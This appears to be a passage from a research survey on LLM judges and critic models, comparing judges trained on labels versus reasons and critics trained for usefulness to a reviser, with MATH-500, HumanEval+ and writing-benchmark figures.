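The evidence suggests that judges trained on reasons write critiques that are more useful for writing a new response. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a 7B judge picked the best two of a small model's responses and critiqued them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the critiques to write a new response. The table shows the share of problems solved.

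| Method | Math (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 62.9% | 77.1% |
| Revision, judge trained on labels only | 67.0% | 82.3% |
| Revision, judge trained on labels and reasons | 68.4% | 87.2% |

Gemini is far stronger than the model whose responses it revised, so it may have fixed some errors that no critique mentioned, despite instructions to follow only the critiques. The experiment had no baseline in which Gemini revised responses without a critique. The difference between the two judges is more informative, but the better judge may also have picked better responses to revise. When two other models did the editing, *EnGRICH* found larger gains from its critiques than from those of competing judges.

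In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested what makes a critique useful to a reviser. They held the original response fixed and varied the size of either the critic model or the reviser model. A judge model rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average the revisions hardly improved. Larger revisers followed the same critiques more closely and improved the responses more.

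They then trained an 8B critic with a reward that depends on whether the critique targets a real weakness, whether the reviser acts on it, and whether that aspect of the response improves. Its critiques led to better results than those from a 120B model without this training, and better results than those from critics trained only on critique quality or only on revision quality. Alternately training the critic and an 8B writer raised the writer's score on a writing benchmark from 72.3 to 76.7. These critics assess single responses and give no preference label, so a critique can be useful without a verdict to explain.
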